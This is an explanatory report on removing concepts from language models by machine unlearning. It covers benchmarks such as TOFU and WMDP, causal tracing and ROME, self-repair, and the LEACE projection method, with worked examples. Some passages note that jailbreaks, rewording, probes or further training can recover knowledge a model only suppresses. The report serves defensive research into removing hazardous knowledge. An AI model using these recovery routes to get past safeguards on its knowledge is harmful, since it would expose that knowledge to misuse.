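# Editing concepts out of neural networks: whether it removes knowledge, and how far it generalises

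## What it would mean to remove a concept from a neural network

Concept editing means changing a trained neural network so that it loses what it learned about one subject and keeps the rest. It belongs to machine unlearning, a field that began with deleting one person's data from a trained model and now includes broader targets, such as a branch of virology or a series of novels. Researchers can often make a language model stop producing text about such a subject. It is harder to tell whether the knowledge is gone or still in the network but unused, because a user may see the same output in both cases.

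A harmless running example comes from *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. A good edit would leave the model unable to name Harry's school or friends, without affecting its knowledge of other fantasy novels or Prince Harry, or its ability to use the ordinary English in which the books are written. Before the edit, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Afterwards, it completed the sentence with "a talking cat and a dragon", and it described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

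A concept, in this sense, is a body of linked knowledge. To lose the concept of Harry Potter, a model has to lose links such as those between Harry Potter and magic, or between Harry Potter and Hogwarts. Eldan and Russinovich considered swapping the model's internal entry for "Harry" with the entry for a plain name such as "Jon", but rejected the idea because a user could still reach the knowledge by making the same swap in the question and translating the answer back.

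### How a language model holds a concept

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a token embedding for each: a list of numbers, several thousand long in a model of moderate size. A stack of blocks then revises the list at every position in the text. Within a block, the attention layer lets each position draw on earlier ones, so that the list at "Potter" comes to reflect the "Harry" before it. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the list *x* by one table of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by another table:

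MLP(*x*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x*)

Both layers add their output to the list they received. Researchers think the MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Roughly, *W*₁ responds to a pattern such as "Harry Potter", and *W*₂ adds numbers that make "wizard" more likely later on.

After the last block, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When the text was "Harry Potter studies", the unedited Llama model gave "magic" a 22% probability of coming next and "the" 9%. After 120 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's training, the probabilities were zero for "magic" and 57% for "the".

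The model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, which include the embeddings and the tables *W*₁ and *W*₂, are stored numbers that are set during training and then stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each input. When the model processes a soup recipe, its activations need not contain any information about Hogwarts, but its weights still allow it to produce Hogwarts when a prompt calls for it.

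Many concepts seem to lie along directions in the space of activations. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) computed such directions by giving a model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the same topic, and taking the difference between the two activations. For the running example, one could average the activations over passages from Harry Potter and subtract the average over other fantasy novels. The dot product of a new activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and an edit can subtract the activation's component along that direction.

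However, the directions for different concepts can overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but models appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. They can do this by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition, because a high-dimensional space holds a huge number of them. Suppose that the directions for Harry Potter and Prince Harry each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. An activation that carries only Prince Harry, at strength 1, will also register as Harry Potter at strength 0.3. Deleting the Potter component leaves Prince Harry at 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. That loss is small, but a broad concept may take up many directions, and deleting each one can weaken other concepts that overlap with it.

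### Why anyone wants removal, and why they do not simply retrain

Privacy was the first reason for wanting to remove information from trained models. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace policy interest in unlearning to around 2016 and to the European Union's data protection regulation, whose Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Whether that right covers a model trained on the data is still in dispute.

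Copyright is a second motive for removing a concept, and Harry Potter is a real example. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so completely that it could generate a nearly verbatim copy of the whole book from the first few words. This could not be luck, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a given run of 50 tokens only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues argue that such a model may itself legally count as a copy, perhaps even if nobody has a practical way to extract the text. In that case, stopping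 the model from producing the text would not resolve the copyright complaint.

Safety researchers worry about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers mostly train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, and attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the refusal. Li and colleagues reason that a model without the knowledge could not reveal it even after a successful jailbreak. They were considering models that companies keep on their own servers. Removal must meet a stricter standard for open weights, which anyone can download, because the person who holds the weights can discard any filter, inspect the activations and train the model further.

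The obvious way to remove a concept is to delete the texts that contain it and train a new model from scratch. According to Eldan and Russinovich, training Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), or 21 years on a single chip, while their edit took about one hour. Llama 2 7B is small by present standards. A developer might also face thousands of separate requests, although Bogen and colleagues point out that it could group them and retrain periodically. Someone would still have to find every relevant text first, which is hard for a subject like Harry Potter that appears all over the web.

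### Three claims about an edited model

"The model has forgotten Harry Potter" can mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

- The model does not say it. Questions about Hogwarts bring out ignorance, invention or a refusal.
- Its activations do not carry it. While the model processes a passage about Harry, nobody can read from its activations any fact about him that the passage leaves out.
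- Its weights cannot readily give it back. No rewording, tampering with activations or modest further training restores the knowledge.

A model that stops stating what it learned may still know it. The simplest case is a chatbot trained to answer "I don't know" to anything about Harry Potter. In a less obvious case, from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), researchers asked a model that had supposedly unlearned the books "Who is Harry Potter?" in Russian. It replied, in Russian, that he is a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) shows the same effect in a controlled experiment without any deliberate edit. The researchers trained a transformer on two separate sets of facts, then on new facts that overlapped with only one of them. Recall of the other set collapsed but recovered as training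 continued, although the model never saw those facts again. The knowledge must therefore have remained in the weights while the model was failing to produce it.

A concept's absence from a network's activations does not prove that it has been removed either. Researchers usually examine activations with a probe, a simple predictor trained to detect a concept in them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that probes scored poorly on models that had undergone one prominent edit, yet jailbreaks could extract the knowledge from them. A probe measures only what the weights compute for the inputs tested, and other inputs may use the same weights differently.

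In this report, suppression means that a model no longer expresses knowledge but still holds it in recoverable form. Removal is usually defined by comparison with a retain-only model, which is a new model trained on all the training data except the forget set (the texts that represent what the model should lose). *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), for instance, counts unlearning as successful if the edited model behaves like one retrained without the forget set. For full removal, the two models must be alike in more than their answers. Knowledge of Harry Potter, for example, should be no easier to recover from the edited model than from the retain-only model, whether by questioning, by inspection or by a relearning test, in which researchers train the model further on related material and measure how fast the knowledge comes back.

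A retain-only model would still process the sentence "Harry flew over the castle on his broomstick" as a sentence about a boy, a castle and magic, so an edit should not be required to leave the activations blank there. An edit that did so would have damaged the model's ability to process fantasy novels in general.

Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition, in terms of information. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and *U* the edit. The edit fully removes the answer if and only if

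*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine that Rowling had tossed a coin to decide whether Harry's owl would be called Hedwig or Gudrun. Training on the two versions of the books would give different weights. After a perfect edit, someone who studied the weights for as long as they liked could do no better than guess how the coin had fallen. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, and no one can compute the quantity for a real model. It is an ideal, which experiments approach from one side: an attack that recovers the answer proves that the information was there, while a failed attack leaves open that a better one would succeed.

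Comparison with a retain-only model has its own difficulty, because the result depends on what the forget set includes. If it includes only Rowling's seven novels, the new model will still learn about Hogwarts from reviews, encyclopaedias and fan fiction. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce images that resemble him, because models generalise beyond their data. For this reason they put the "gold standard" of retraining in quotation marks. Retraining guarantees that the excluded data had no influence on the weights, but not that the model lacks the concept.

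### Forget sets, retain sets and two benchmarks

In practice, researchers rarely have a full-size model trained only on the data to be retained, so they test the edited model instead. Alongside the forget set, they use a retain set representing what the model should keep. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, say an edited model should show no trace of the concept, keep its other abilities, and still write fluently when the erased subject comes up. If the model produced gibberish when asked about Hogwarts, a user could tell that someone had tampered with it.

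Many of the tests, including the Harry Potter quiz that Gandikota and colleagues used, are multiple-choice questions with four options. Blind guessing scores 25%, so researchers treat a fall to about 25% as success. But a model that still holds the answers and has lost the ability to pick them out would also score about 25%. A score far below 25% suggests that the model still has some information about which answers are right, because it generally needs that information to avoid them more often than chance. Scores on small tests also vary by chance. On 157 questions, the size of the test sets in Deeb and Roger's experiments, blind guessing scores between about 18% and 32% in 95% of cases.

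WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the main benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had specialists write several thousand four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and the team removed whatever it judged too sensitive to publish. Before any edit, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of the biology questions and 42.9% of the security questions correctly. The edit uses separate text instead of the questions. The forget set is research papers for biology and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for computer security, and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia. Researchers then check for side effects with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. This setup is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

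TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, instead uses invented knowledge. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They taught these to a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of texts. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the others form the retain set. Questions about real authors and about the wider world show how far any damage spreads. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

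TOFU's standard of comparison takes little compute to produce. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the retained authors only, so this copy is never trained on the others. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute how probable a model makes several wrong answers relative to a reworded right one. A statistical test then checks whether the edited model and the retain-only copy could have produced the same distribution of ratios. This test can detect a model that still gives the right answer a relatively high probability without producing it, which a count of correct answers would miss. But it still tests output, so passing it supports only the claim about what the model outputs.

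Another drawback of invented facts is that they may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Knowledge of Harry Potter comes from pretraining and is entangled with knowledge of owls, boarding schools and British English, whereas invented facts are added later by fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that take both images and text. They matched real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones, taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning procedure to all. The fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly.

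They also offer a proof that may explain this. Someone who wants to undo fine-tuning can in principle restore the earlier weights and lose nothing else. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier state, and under the proof's assumptions, any edit that pushes it below a set threshold must also remove some other knowledge. The proof does not show how much other knowledge a real model would lose, but it does show that benchmarks of invented facts can be solved by restoring earlier weights, while the Harry Potter problem cannot.

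The model may never have learned some of those facts. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) traced where a model fine-tuned on one image-and-text benchmark stored its invented identities, and found only negligible or scattered effects. An edit to that model would be credited with removing something the model had barely learned. TOFU seems less prone to this problem, since Llama 2 7B reproduced its answers almost word for word after fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues chose invented authors to stand in for private people whom the training data mention only once or twice. Success on TOFU is therefore some evidence that an edit can remove knowledge of such a person, but much weaker evidence that it can remove a concept as widespread as Harry Potter.

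## Finding where a concept is held, and whether that shows where to edit

Many edits begin with a search for the weights to change. An editor who wants to remove Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B, for example, has to choose among about seven billion. Some search methods show only a correlation, meaning that certain numbers inside the model vary with the presence of the concept. Others show a cause, because the researcher alters the numbers and observes what happens to the output.

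### Looking for a concept in activations

The simplest method, difference of means, takes the average activation over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and scales the result to a direction *v* of length 1. This takes no training, but the direction reflects everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the Potter passages come from British novels and the others from American newspapers, *v* will partly measure British spelling. The method finds a correlation, and its accuracy depends on how closely the two sets of texts match in other respects.

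A probe learns from labelled examples which direction best separates the two classes. A common kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that the concept is present as 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), where *h* is the activation and training sets the direction *w* and the constant *b*. Researchers can train one probe per layer to see where information first appears. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* for the sports that athletes play. In Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, the probes became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7, which suggests that the model looks up the sport there. This too is a correlation, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

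Both methods need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not: it is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the decomposition as

*c* = *e* + β₁*v*₁ + β₂*v*₂ + … + βₖ*v*ₖ

where *c* is what a layer adds to the running list of numbers, each *v*ᵢ is a feature, βᵢ is its strength, *e* is the part left unexplained, and *k* is usually below 500. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strong. The name records a correlation, and they have to amplify or delete the feature to find out whether it affects the output.

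Patrawala and colleagues also found a reason to distrust features taken from a single layer. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, and in some directions the reversal was complete. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate readings of a word and the next removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a Harry Potter feature might become active on the "Harry" in "Prince Harry" and vanish one layer later, so deleting it where it appeared would change almost nothing.

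### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Activations show a concept only while the model processes a relevant text, so Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts in the weights in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, the columns of the table *W*₂, in amounts that depend on the input. The model uses another table to turn its final activation into token scores. Multiplying a column of *W*₂ by that table gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens often share a theme. For one column in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, they include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

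The model has 352,256 such columns. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% of them with a simple numerical score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining column expressed a concept, and checked the best by hand. This left 130 candidates in Llama and 245 in OLMo 7B, another open model. These steps showed only a correlation between columns and words, so they then added random noise to one column at a time and asked the model about that column's concept and five others. They kept a column only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. This causal test ruled out 19.2% of the candidates in Llama and 26.5% in OLMo. A convincing list of words is therefore good but fallible evidence of a column's role. The method also finds only concepts that have a column largely to themselves, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts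 may not.

### Causal tracing

Activation patching tests for a cause from the start. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, define it as substituting activations between runs of one model on different inputs. (Patching between two models can also measure what an edit has left behind.) Causal tracing is a form of patching designed for facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

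1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the token embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and layer put back the saved activation. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect for that place.

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, it would have recovered half of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where the model carries the fact. In practice, researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so the map is somewhat imprecise.

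A large tracing effect is causal evidence that restoring an activation is enough to recover the answer in a damaged run. But it does not identify the weights that produced the activation, or show that the model could not produce the answer without it.

### Turning a direction into an edit

Once a researcher has a direction *v* of length 1, directional ablation removes it from an activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

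If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is *h* = (2, 1), then *v*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6) from *h* leaves the new activation *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6), and *v*·*h*′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

This edit has to run every time the model does, and anyone who holds the weights can switch it off. To make it permanent, an editor can change the matrix *W* that produces the activation:

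*W*′ = *W* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

Here *v*ᵀ is *v* written as a row. Suppose *W* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so that it turns the input (1, 0) into the activation (2, 1) above. The edited matrix has rows (0.8, −0.48) and (−0.6, 0.36). It turns the same input into (0.8, −0.6), as before, and its output contains no amount of *v* for any input. But a transformer has many matrices that write to the running list, so the editor must change the token embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP layer. Otherwise, an unedited layer may write the direction back.

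Neither version guarantees that the concept is gone from the activations, because the difference of means gives only one direction and a concept may occupy several. LEACE, a more careful projection, is designed so that no linear probe can recover the concept.

### ROME and the editing of single facts

The best-known attempt to use tracing to guide editing dealt with single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues traced facts to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. They then developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which overwrites a fact in one such layer.

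ROME treats the layer's second table, *W*₂, as a memory that maps keys to values. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out, the key *k* is the input that reaches the table at the end of the subject's name. Suppose that the editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME searches for an output *z* that would make the model say "Paris", and then adds a matrix Δ to the table so that

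(*W*₂ + Δ)*k* ≈ *z*

The simplest Δ that does this is (*z* − *W*₂*k*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*·*k*), which has no effect on inputs at right angles to *k*. ROME adjusts it with statistics from many other subjects, to disturb them less. In either form, Δ is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer.

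Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of true statements paired with false replacements, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new statements perfectly but made it answer nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrongly. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and mostly left other subjects alone. Edits made around the 18th layer generalised best, which agreed with the tracing, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

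ROME replaces facts rather than removing them. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still have everything else it learned about the building. Removing the concept of Harry Potter this way would require overwriting the facts about his friends, his school and his owl one by one.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues pointed out that Meng and colleagues had compared averages. On average, tracing located facts in early and middle layers and edits to those layers worked. If tracing shows where to edit, its results should also match editing success for individual facts. For example, an edit at layer 6 should work better on a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 than on one that traces to layer 18.

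They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each through the network's 28 layers. Many appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect for 1.6%. Combining the two raised the total only to 94.8%.

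ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little on a harder measure, whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. The choice of layer accounted for 27.9% of the variation in that measure, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, for a second model and for a second set of facts.

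In the variant closest to removing a concept, Hase and colleagues lowered the probability of the true answer without inserting a false one. With ROME, tracing again added almost nothing, raising the total from 85.7% to 85.8%. Tracing helped most in an artificial task modelled on tracing itself, where the editor had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, but even there it added only about three percentage points.

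To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information gradually, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation further. On their account, tracing correctly shows where activations carry a fact, but it does not show the best place to change the output. Tracing was still useful in other ways, such as pointing to the last token of the subject's name.

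Hase and colleagues judged an edit by the model's output, and an edit can pass that test by overriding a fact that remains elsewhere in the network. The choice of where to edit could therefore affect whether the knowledge survives, even if it doesn't affect whether the answer changes.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo and colleagues argue that tracing by effect on the output tends to pick out the wrong stage of factual recall. Earlier research had divided recall into a lookup stage, in which MLP layers add facts about the subject to its activation, and an extraction stage, in which later components pick out the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Editing the extraction stage can stop one form of answer while leaving the fact available for other forms.

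They therefore fine-tuned only the lookup MLP layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, aiming to remove or replace the target facts while keeping the others. For 1,567 athletes in three sports, they chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so there they used patching to find the extraction components, and then the MLP layers that contributed most through them. For comparison, they also edited components located by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing.

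One experiment was meant to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. The table gives the percentage of those athletes for whom the edited model still answered "basketball", and the model's score on MMLU, a general exam used to check for side effects.

| Components edited | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
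| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

After an edit located by attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer to the prompt used in training, but it chose the right answer in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. The lookup edit worked much better, with a score of 11.0%. However, that is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and no retained athlete plays basketball, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the word "basketball".

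Guo and colleagues avoid that problem in a second task, which reassigns 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports to wrong sports. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, beating the others by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited by output tracing, and least well after lookup edits. The probe test is not fully independent, because probes had also guided the choice of lookup layers.

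Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost answers, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. But edits to the whole model, to all MLP layers or to random components gave results close to those of lookup edits. On CounterFact, models recovered at most 7% of the lost answers after any edit, so the test barely distinguished between the edits.

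These results support Hase and colleagues' conclusion that output tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and suggest that following it can be worse than editing without locating the concept. The case for editing the lookup layers is more modest. It did better than editing the whole model on multiple-choice questions and lowered MMLU scores less, but an unlocated edit has much of the same advantage over tracing.

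### When other components take over

Researchers who locate a concept by removing parts of a network assume that losing an important part does visible harm. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that this is often false. They gave a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

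When researchers replaced the output of an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If such a layer normally added 10 points to the score for "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 3. A researcher who ranked layers by the damage their removal caused would badly underrate this one.

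Patrawala and colleagues saw a similar response between neighbouring layers. When they removed one layer's contribution, the next layer, which normally opposed it, could begin to reinforce it. They caution that the removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the response may have a different cause from the usual corrections.

How self-repair affects concept removal depends on where the replacement component gets its information. Attention layers move information between positions, so a backup attention layer may fetch the fact from the same lookup layers as the one it replaces. In that case, editing the lookup layers would cut off both. If several MLP layers each hold the fact, as Hase and colleagues' hypothesis allows, an editor has to change all of them. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether later layers rebuild the missing information or only offset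 the effect of its loss on the answer. Either way, an editor who cuts one site should repeat the search, because components that looked unimportant in the intact model may now be producing the answer.

Self-repair is incomplete, and sometimes a single site matters a great deal. In the noise test by Hong and colleagues, damaging one column out of 352,256 was enough to change Llama's answers about 105 concepts, including Harry Potter. They measured the change by how much the wording of the new answers overlapped with the old. This shows that the column helped to produce the answers, but not how much the other columns hold about Harry Potter.

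## What mathematics guarantees when a concept is projected out of activations

After directional ablation, a probe might still find the concept in a model's activations. Researchers have proved exactly when a linear predictor, which scores an activation *x* as *w*·*x* + *b*, cannot find it. This result is relevant to the claim that an edited model's activations do not carry a concept, but it holds only under conditions that matter a great deal in practice.

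### From repeated projection to a single one

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Delete from every activation the component that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

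One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each reveal part of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which represents each English word as a fixed list of numbers. They used the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. Before any projection, a linear classifier distinguished the male words from the female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still identified the gender of 85.0% of the words.

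INLP can also delete a lot of unrelated information. Each round removes one dimension for a concept with two classes, and more for a concept with many. Other researchers used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early Google language model. After 20 rounds, it had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

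In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference between the two class means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

### When a linear predictor can learn nothing

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows why one projection can be enough. Let *x* be an activation and *z* the concept's label. The paper proves that no linear predictor of *z* from *x* trained with a convex loss can do better than a constant guess if and only if every component of *x* has zero covariance with *z*. For a concept with classes, such as "about Harry Potter" and "not about Harry Potter", zero covariance means that every class has the same mean activation.

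Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is convex if the loss of an average of predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss.

When all classes have the same mean activation, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class does not increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, that average equals its prediction at the class's mean activation. The means are equal, so the replacement predictions are all the same and amount to a constant guess.

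For the other half of the theorem, suppose that two classes have different means, *μ*₁ with the concept and *μ*₀ without it. Start logistic regression from the best constant guess: set *w* to zero and have the model always output *p*, the proportion of examples with the concept. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is then

−*p*(1 − *p*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

This is not zero, so moving *w* a small step in the direction *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant guess.

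For a single yes-or-no label, directional ablation along the exact difference of means is therefore enough to stop linear predictors from recovering the label on the data used to compute that difference. A concept with more classes has more differences between means, so the editor may have to remove more directions, up to 17 for the 18 parts of speech. The theorem also explains why INLP needs so many rounds. The direction a trained classifier uses is generally not the difference of means, so deleting it leaves the means unequal.

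### The smallest edit that works

Many edits make the class means equal. Setting every activation to zero would do it, but would destroy everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that achieves equal means with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, it is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *s* · (*s*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)) / (*s*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*s*)

Here *μ* is the mean activation, *Σ* is the matrix of covariances between its components, and *s* lists the covariance of each component with the label *z*. For two classes, *s* is parallel to the difference between the class means. The fraction estimates how strongly the concept is present, and the edit subtracts that multiple of *s*. The fraction's covariance with *z* is 1, so the covariance of *r*(*x*) with *z* is *s* − *s* = 0, as the theorem requires.

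Directional ablation also moves activations along *s*, but not by the same distance as LEACE. Ablation computes the distance from the dot product of the activation with *s*, whereas LEACE uses *Σ* to account for correlations between components.

A small example shows what this gains. Let *z* be +1 or −1 equally often, let *n* be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the activation be *x* = (*z* + *n*, *n*). Then:

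- *μ* = (0, 0) and *s* = (1, 0), because only the first component varies with the label.
- *Σ* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).
- *s*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*x* = (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z*, and *s*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*s* = 1.

LEACE therefore subtracts *z* from the first component and leaves the second alone. The table compares it with the other edits.

| Edit | Edited activation | Mean squared change |
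|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (*n*, *n*) | 1 |
| Orthogonal projection along *s* | (0, *n*) | 2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |

All three methods remove the label. Orthogonal projection, the operation behind directional ablation, deletes the whole first component, including the noise, which in a real model might be information about something else. LEACE uses the second component to calculate how much of the first is noise, and keeps that part. INLP does worst here. Its first classifier subtracts the second component from the first, which gives *z* exactly. Deleting that direction leaves (*z* + 2*n*)/2 in both components, which still depends on the label, so a second round must delete everything that remains.

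On real data, LEACE can remove one concept with little effect on how well another can be predicted. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Erasing parts of speech at every layer

The work on those biographies involved only the last layer of a network. Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing to erase a concept throughout a language model by applying LEACE to the input of every transformer block. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so edits fitted separately on the intact model might not erase the concept when applied together.

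They scrubbed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from three LLaMA models and four Pythia models. They fitted the scrubbing on about four million tokens labelled by a tagging program and measured its effect on another four million. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions at each layer. The table gives results for four of the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better. The last column gives the score for predictions based only on how common each token is.

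| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

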